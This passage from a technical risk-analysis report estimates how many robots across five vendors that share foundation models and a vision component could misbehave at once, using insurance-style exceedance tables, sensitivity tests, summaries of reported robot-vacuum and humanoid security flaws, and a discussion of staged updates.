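Testing both models on the same scenes would give a factor of 70 in every row. The objection therefore holds for the top row but not the bottom one. It doesn't apply when robots actually receive the same input, such as a date, a faulty map or a message from a shared cloud service.

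Same-input tests can also underestimate how often different makers' robots fail together. Suppose fog occurs on one day in 100. In fog, half of all scenes are hard for maker A's model and the other half are hard for maker B's. Each model fails half the time on its own hard scenes and once in 1,000 on all other scenes. When tested on the same scenes, the two models fail together about half as often as independent models would, which makes them look very diverse. On a foggy day, however, each robot faces its own scene, and about a quarter of each maker's robots are failing at any moment. Over the year, an A robot and a B robot fail at the same moment about 51 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

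An analyst can avoid both errors by organising the tests by condition, such as fog, low sun or a wet floor. For each condition, the tester runs every maker's shipped model on a varied set of scenes and records its failure rate. If an A robot and a B robot see separate scenes, the chance that both fail under that condition is the product of their two rates. The overall joint failure rate is the sum of these products, each weighted by how often its condition occurs. Each maker's failure rate under a condition is also an estimate of the affected fraction of its fleet.

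For inputs that reach every robot unchanged, testers need to run matched tests and count joint failures directly. If the true joint failure rate were 0.0025, as in the first example, 2,000 matched tests would produce five joint failures on average, with less than a 1% chance of producing none. Showing that two models fail together no more often than independent models would takes far more tests. With p at 0.00599, testers would need about 84,000 matched tests with no joint failures to bring the 95% upper limit down to the rate expected under independence.

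Both kinds of test cover only conditions and inputs that somebody thought to include. An analyst without access to the models can use a scoring checklist instead, like the one Shorthill and colleagues adapted for reactor software, but the resulting figure would depend on judgement.

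## Calculating the worst case for several vendors

After estimating exposure, shock frequencies, affected fractions and the links between vendors, an analyst can combine the estimates by multiplying and adding. Insurers do the same for hurricanes and earthquakes, and much of their method also applies to robots.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

A manager who asks for the worst case may want any of three numbers.

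The exposure bound is the total number of exposed robots. No single shock can make more robots misbehave than that, and the analyst can calculate it without a frequency. Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013), a guide for staff in the London insurance market, uses "worst case" in this sense. It points out that an insurer can't get its worst possible loss from any model, and that the only sensible answer is a total loss.

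The manager may instead want the number of robots misbehaving at once that would be exceeded at a stated frequency, such as once in 250 years on average. Insurers call the 250 years a return period. The chance of exceeding that number is 0.4% in any one year, including the next.

The third number is the average given a shock, taken either over all shocks or only over those above a chosen size. Insurers call the second kind tail value at risk and use it to express how bad things could get. According to the guide, this average depends on the extreme end of the model, where models are always fairly weak.

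For the fleet below, the exposure bound is 50,000 robots, the number exceeded no more than once in 250 years is 12,000, and the average over all shocks is about 700. Calling one of these "the worst case" without specifying which could mislead readers, because the largest is about 70 times the smallest.

All three numbers describe a single event. Insurers also calculate yearly totals, which can be much larger. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) simulates ten years with ten losses in each. In the worst year, the largest loss was about 3,300 and the total was about 7,100. A yearly total would help an operator budget for repairs, but the number of robots misbehaving at once depends on the largest event.

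### Five vendors, two models and one vision component

Every input in this example is invented. Five vendors run 100,000 robots, and half of each vendor's robots are active at any time.

| Vendor | Robots | Active robots | Foundation model | Vision component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 20,000 | Model 1 | Shared |
| B | 25,000 | 12,500 | Model 1 | Shared |
| C | 15,000 | 7,500 | Model 1 | Shared |
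| D | 10,000 | 5,000 | Model 2 | Shared |
| E | 10,000 | 5,000 | Model 2 | Shared |

Shocks can start in three layers. Each vendor's own software and servers cause 0.1 shocks a year, each foundation model causes 0.02, and the vision component causes 0.002. Whatever its source, a shock affects 1% of the exposed robots with probability 0.70, 10% with probability 0.25 and 60% with probability 0.05.

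The analyst first multiplies the number of exposed robots by each possible fraction:

| Source of the shock | Shocks per year | Exposed robots | If 1% misbehave | If 10% misbehave | If 60% misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 0.1 | 20,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Vendor B | 0.1 | 12,500 | 125 | 1,250 | 7,500 |
| Vendor C | 0.1 | 7,500 | 75 | 750 | 4,500 |
| Vendor D | 0.1 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 | 3,000 |
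| Vendor E | 0.1 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Model 1 | 0.02 | 40,000 | 400 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Model 2 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Vision component | 0.002 | 50,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 30,000 |

The frequency of each of the 24 outcomes is the shock rate times the probability that the shock affects that fraction of exposed robots. For example, a model 1 shock that affects 60% of exposed robots happens 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

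To find how often more than 10,000 robots misbehave together, the analyst adds the frequencies of all the outcomes above 10,000. There are three of them, from vendor A, model 1 and the vision component:

0.005 + 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0061 a year.

The same addition for other thresholds gives the exceedance frequencies:

| More than this many robots misbehave at once | Frequency per year | About once in |
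|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.178 | 6 years |
| 1,500 | 0.058 | 17 years |
| 3,500 | 0.023 | 44 years |
| 10,000 | 0.0061 | 160 years |
| 20,000 | 0.0011 | 900 years |
| 25,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 35,000 | 0 | never, with these inputs |

The upper bound is 50,000 robots, or 100,000 if every robot is active. The last row is zero because nobody entered an affected fraction above 60%, so it does not show that more than 35,000 robots could never misbehave together.

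According to the documentation of aggregate, a software package for this kind of calculation, the addition assumes that each type of event occurs at random at its own yearly rate. Each type's share of all events is therefore its rate divided by the total. The total here is 0.542 shocks a year, so about 1% of shocks affect more than 10,000 robots. The average shock affects 698 robots, but half of all shocks affect 125 or fewer. Shocks that affect more than 10,000 robots affect about 14,000 on average.

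### Reading the exceedance table

With only 24 possible outcomes, a small change in the chosen frequency can change the answer a lot. The number exceeded no more than once in 160 years is 7,500 robots, but for once in 170 years it is 12,000. The Lloyd's Market Association warns of similar jumps in catastrophe models, which also rest on a limited set of events. Publishing the whole table is safer than publishing one row.

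The analyst also can't add up each vendor's figure to get the figure for the whole group. In the Lloyd's guide, one set of earthquakes has a 100-year loss of about 11,000 and one set of hurricanes about 12,500. The 100-year loss for both together is about 13,500, far below the sum of 23,500, because the worst earthquake and the worst hurricane rarely come in the same year.

For the five vendors, adding gives an answer that is too low:

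| | Number exceeded no more than once in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Vendor A alone | 2,000 |
| Vendor B alone | 1,250 |
| Vendor C alone | 750 |
| Vendor D alone | 500 |
| Vendor E alone | 500 |
| Sum of the five | 5,000 |
| All five calculated together | 7,500 |

Counting shocks from all three layers, each vendor loses 60% of its active robots only about once in 160 years, so its own 100-year figure doesn't include a loss that large. But with five vendors, at least one of them loses that share about once in 37 years. The guide explains the effect with dice. A 100-sided die shows 100 once in 100 rolls, but someone rolling ten of them together will see a 100 about once in ten rolls. A regulator who collected a 100-year figure from each vendor would also need the underlying events to calculate the worst case across vendors.

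### Leaving out the shared layers

If the analyst knows the five vendors but not who supplies their models and vision component, the last three rows of the table of outcomes disappear, and the largest remaining outcome is vendor A's 12,000. The estimated frequency of more than 10,000 robots misbehaving at once falls only from 0.0061 to 0.005 a year, but the estimate for more than 20,000 falls from 0.0011 to zero.

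The omission would be hard to notice from experience, because the shared layers cause only 8% of all shocks. Over ten years, the analyst would expect 5.4 shocks with the shared layers included and 5.0 without them.

If vendors shared no layers, a very large event would require shocks at separate vendors to coincide. Vendors A and B could each lose 60% of their active robots on the same day, for a total of 19,500. If the shocks are independent, they happen within a day of each other about once in 7 million years. A single model 1 shock, which affects 24,000 robots, happens about 7,000 times as often.

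### Changing the inputs

None of the example's inputs comes from data, so the analyst should vary each one to see which affect the result. In the second row below, the extra probability comes from the 1% case.

| Change to the inputs | Over 10,000 | Over 20,000 | Over 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0061 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of the 60% case is 0.20 instead of 0.05 | 0.0244 | 0.0044 | 0.0004 |
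| The largest fraction is 90% instead of 60% | 0.0111 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Vendor shocks are twice as frequent | 0.0111 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Model shocks are twice as frequent | 0.0071 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Vision shocks are ten times as frequent | 0.0070 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| All robots are active | 0.0121 | 0.0061 | 0.0011 |

Raising the probability of the 60% case to 0.20 quadruples all three frequencies, because only shocks that affect 60% of exposed robots exceed 10,000 robots. Doubling the rate of vendor shocks, which make up 92% of all shocks, doesn't change the frequency of events above 20,000 robots, so an operator wouldn't learn anything about the largest events by measuring that rate more precisely.

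Changes to the assumptions also compound. If all robots are active and the 60% case has a probability of 0.20, more than 25,000 robots misbehave together about once every 230 years instead of once every 10,000 years.

The assumption that half the robots are active could mean that half are working at any hour, or that all of them work during the day and none at night. In the second case, 100,000 robots are exposed to a daytime shock. If shocks are equally likely at any hour, the frequency of events involving more than 20,000 robots is then 0.003 a year, nearly three times the original figure, although average activity is the same. The frequency is even higher if daytime conditions trigger most shocks.

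The most important assumption doesn't appear among the inputs. The calculation takes a model 1 shock to affect the same fraction of A's, B's and C's robots. But the three vendors have adapted the model separately, and their versions may respond differently. At the other extreme, each vendor's fraction is independent of the others', though still 1%, 10% or 60% with the same probabilities. A model 1 shock then exceeds 20,000 robots only if A and B both lose 60% and C loses at least 10%, which has a probability of

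0.05 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.00075

instead of 0.05. If the vendors also respond independently to vision shocks, the total frequency above 20,000 falls from once in 900 years to about once in 54,000 years. The average number of robots per shock is still 698, and the frequency above 10,000 hardly moves. Real vendors probably lie somewhere between the two extremes, and matched tests of their models are the most direct way to find out where. Those tests could change the frequency above 20,000 by a factor of up to 60, far more than any row of the table does.

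### How much experience a rate of 0.002 would need

The vision component's rate of 0.002 per year means one shock every 500 years on average. An operator would need about 3/0.002 = 1,500 years without a shock to support that rate with 95% confidence from experience alone.

| Layer | Assumed shocks per year | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.1 | 30 |
| One model | 0.02 | 150 |
| Vision component | 0.002 | 1,500 |

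If the component has been in use for five years without a shock, its record is consistent with any rate up to 0.6 shocks a year, which is 300 times the assumed rate. At 0.6 shocks a year and with the same affected fractions, more than 25,000 robots would misbehave together about once every 33 years instead of once every 10,000.

Records from other industries help only a little, because even the U.S. nuclear database that Ma and colleagues describe lists only two complete group failures from 2017 to 2020.

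The 0.002 therefore has to come from an argument. An engineer might estimate a 1% chance that the component contains a serious hidden defect and a 20% chance per year that something triggers it across the whole fleet, which multiply to 0.002 per year. These two estimates are easier to criticise than a single rate, because a tester can look for defects directly and a meteorologist or network engineer can say how often the trigger occurs. But if the true chance of a defect were 10%, the rate would be 0.02, and five years without a fleet-wide failure would do little to reveal the mistake.

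### Deliberate attacks

None of these frequencies includes deliberate attacks. An accident affects whichever robots happen to encounter the trigger, but an attacker can look for the channel that reaches the most robots, find a command they will all obey, and choose when to send it.

In 2026, a researcher who publishes as tokay0 took a digital certificate from the memory of a Shark robot vacuum. Anyone who held the certificate could send commands through the maker's cloud service to any Shark vacuum in the same region. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that he watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. He takes the replies from 673,816 of those vacuums as confirmation that they would run such commands. He tried the attack only on vacuums he had bought himself. The maker has since fixed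 the flaw, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a similar case that happened by accident. An owner who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller extracted the security token for his own machine, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DJI later issued a fix, according to *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (OECD, 2026). In both cases, the number of machines within reach depended on how many the servers would let one credential control, which could not have been estimated from a record of past malfunctions.

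Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. They disagree with some risk analysts who have argued that an attack can be assigned a probability like any other event, given what the analyst knows. In their example, an attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both.

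If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, the defender should divide the defence between A and B. There is a 40% chance that B won't work, in which case the attacker switches to A. Dividing the defence saves an expected 576,000 lives, while defending only against B saves 540,000. A conventional analysis would recommend defending only against B, even though the defender's figures of 30% and 60% are correct, because it predicts that the attacker will choose B.

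Publishing the analysis can also change the risk. If an attacker reads it and avoids the plans ranked as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. In a follow-up, Brown and Cox warn that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

For the same reason, the analyst shouldn't apply the vision component's accident rate of 0.002 to an attack through its supplier. The affected fractions don't apply either, since a valid command could work on every robot that receives it. The exposure bound is the safer figure, and the analyst should calculate it for each channel. An intruder in vendor A's cloud could reach 40,000 robots, and one who could send software through the vision supplier could reach all 100,000. The bound has to include idle robots, because the attacker may be able to switch them on or wait until most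 are working.

Dividing robots into separate regions can reduce the bound. In the Shark case, a certificate worked only in its own region. If vendor A divided its 40,000 robots equally among four such regions, one stolen certificate would reach 10,000. But certificates from Shark's other regions had the same faulty permissions, so an attacker with one vacuum from each region could have reached every region. Separation therefore limits the effect of one stolen credential much better than the effect of a design mistake repeated in every region.

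Counting only the robots with faulty certificates can also leave out robots that an attacker could control. One of the researcher's vacuums had a correctly restricted certificate, which nobody could have used to attack other machines, but the vacuum still obeyed commands sent with the older vacuum's certificate.

Some attacks could spread without a shared server. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Unitree's G1 humanoid robot that let an attacker take control of it over Bluetooth. The researcher who found the flaw says one hacked G1 could infect the next one in range, but he tested this only on two robots in one room. For such a flaw, the bound is the number of vulnerable robots the infection could eventually reach, including robots that move between sites.

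The bound has a serious weakness, which is that it contains no frequency. It can't show whether attacks deserve more money than accidents, and a fleet with excellent security may have the same bound as one with none. Brown and Cox suggest considering a range of attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss. Suppose that an attack through the vision supplier would succeed with a probability between 1% and 10%, and one through vendor A's cloud with a probability between 5% and 20%. These are the options if the attacker will try one of the two:

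| Defence | Largest expected number, vision supplier | Largest expected number, vendor A's cloud | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure only the vision supplier | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Secure only vendor A's cloud | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Halve the chance of success in both | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

The third option has the smallest maximum, and the operator can choose it without deciding which attack is more likely. The choice still depends on the probability ranges, but a range is easier to defend than a single probability.

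### Staged updates

A staged update goes to a small share of the robots first, and to the rest only if those robots behave normally. Suppose the maker of model 1 sends each new version to 5% of the robots that use the model, then waits a day. The first stage reaches 2,000 active robots instead of 40,000. If a faulty version makes 60% of the robots that receive it misbehave straight away, 1,200 robots misbehave instead of 24,000.

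The bound of 2,000 applies only to faults that appear during the waiting day and that someone notices in time to stop the update. Staging won't catch a version that fails on a particular date next year, because by then all 40,000 robots will have it. Staging also doesn't help when a map server or a power cut triggers a defect that was already there.

If updates trigger half of the model and vision shocks, and staged rollout stops 90% of those at the first stage, the frequency of events involving more than 20,000 robots falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0006 a year. The upper bound for the whole fleet is still 50,000 robots, because shocks with other triggers can reach every exposed robot.

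The first stage also has to resemble the rest of the fleet. If all 2,000 robots in it belong to vendor A and work in warehouses, it will miss a fault that appears only in vendor B's version or in hospitals. The maker could choose robots at random within each combination of vendor, workplace and hardware version. It should also send the update at different times to vendors that share a component, so that two first stages don't fail together.

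Staging gives little protection against an attacker who controls the update channel, since that attacker can skip the waiting period. It protects better if each robot installs a new version only when it carries a signature from a second, separately held key. Staging also delays security fixes, and a fix that takes ten days to reach every robot leaves some of them vulnerable for ten days. An operator may reasonably use shorter stages for urgent fixes than for new features.

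### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can begin by using the vendors' lists to add up the robots that carry each component. Lloyd's Market Association recommends keeping raw exposure totals like these as a sense check on the output of complex models. If a shock to model 1 produces more than 40,000 misbehaving robots, or if the groups within one layer add up to more than the whole fleet, the analyst has counted some robots twice.

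According to the guide, models usually fill missing entries with estimates and then show no extra uncertainty in the results. Suppose vendor E hasn't said which foundation model it uses, and the analyst guesses model 2. If E actually uses model 1, a 60% shock to model 1 affects 27,000 robots instead of 24,000. The frequency of events affecting more than 25,000 robots is then 0.0011 a year instead of 0.0001, eleven times as high, although the missing entry covers only about a tenth of the fleet. The reviewer should ask for the result under both possibilities.

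The shock rates can also cause double counting. If vendor A's rate of 0.1 a year came from a log of all its multi-robot incidents, the analyst should have subtracted the 0.022 a year for model 1 and the vision component, which leaves 0.078.

The model can also be checked against the fleet's log. The inputs imply that shocks make an average of 378 robots misbehave each year. A log with far fewer can still be consistent with them, because nearly half of that average comes from the 60% shocks, and 58% of years should have no shock at all. But if the fleet has already had five shocks from one vendor this year, the assumed rate of 0.1 is almost certainly wrong.

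The reviewer can test the tail by replacing the affected fractions with others that fit the same evidence. Lagos and Ávila did this with whole failure models, but three numbers are enough here. Suppose 1.9% of shocks affect every exposed robot and the rest affect 4.4%. The average fraction is still 6.2%, and any two exposed robots still misbehave together as often as before. But more than 35,000 robots now misbehave at the same time about once every 2,400 years, whereas the original inputs gave a frequency of zero. If the analyst has no evidence against the second set of fractions, the report should include the results for both sets.

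The exact wording of a threshold matters because there are so few possible outcomes. Events in which more than 12,000 robots misbehave together occur 0.0011 times a year, but including events with exactly 12,000 raises the rate to 0.0061 times a year.

Finally, the reviewer should ask whether the analyst measured each input, borrowed it from other equipment or chose it by judgement. Attacks need a separate line with their own exposure bound, and a claim that a known flaw no longer matters needs proof of a fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database of robot security flaws in which only 127 of 255 records had a confirmed fix.
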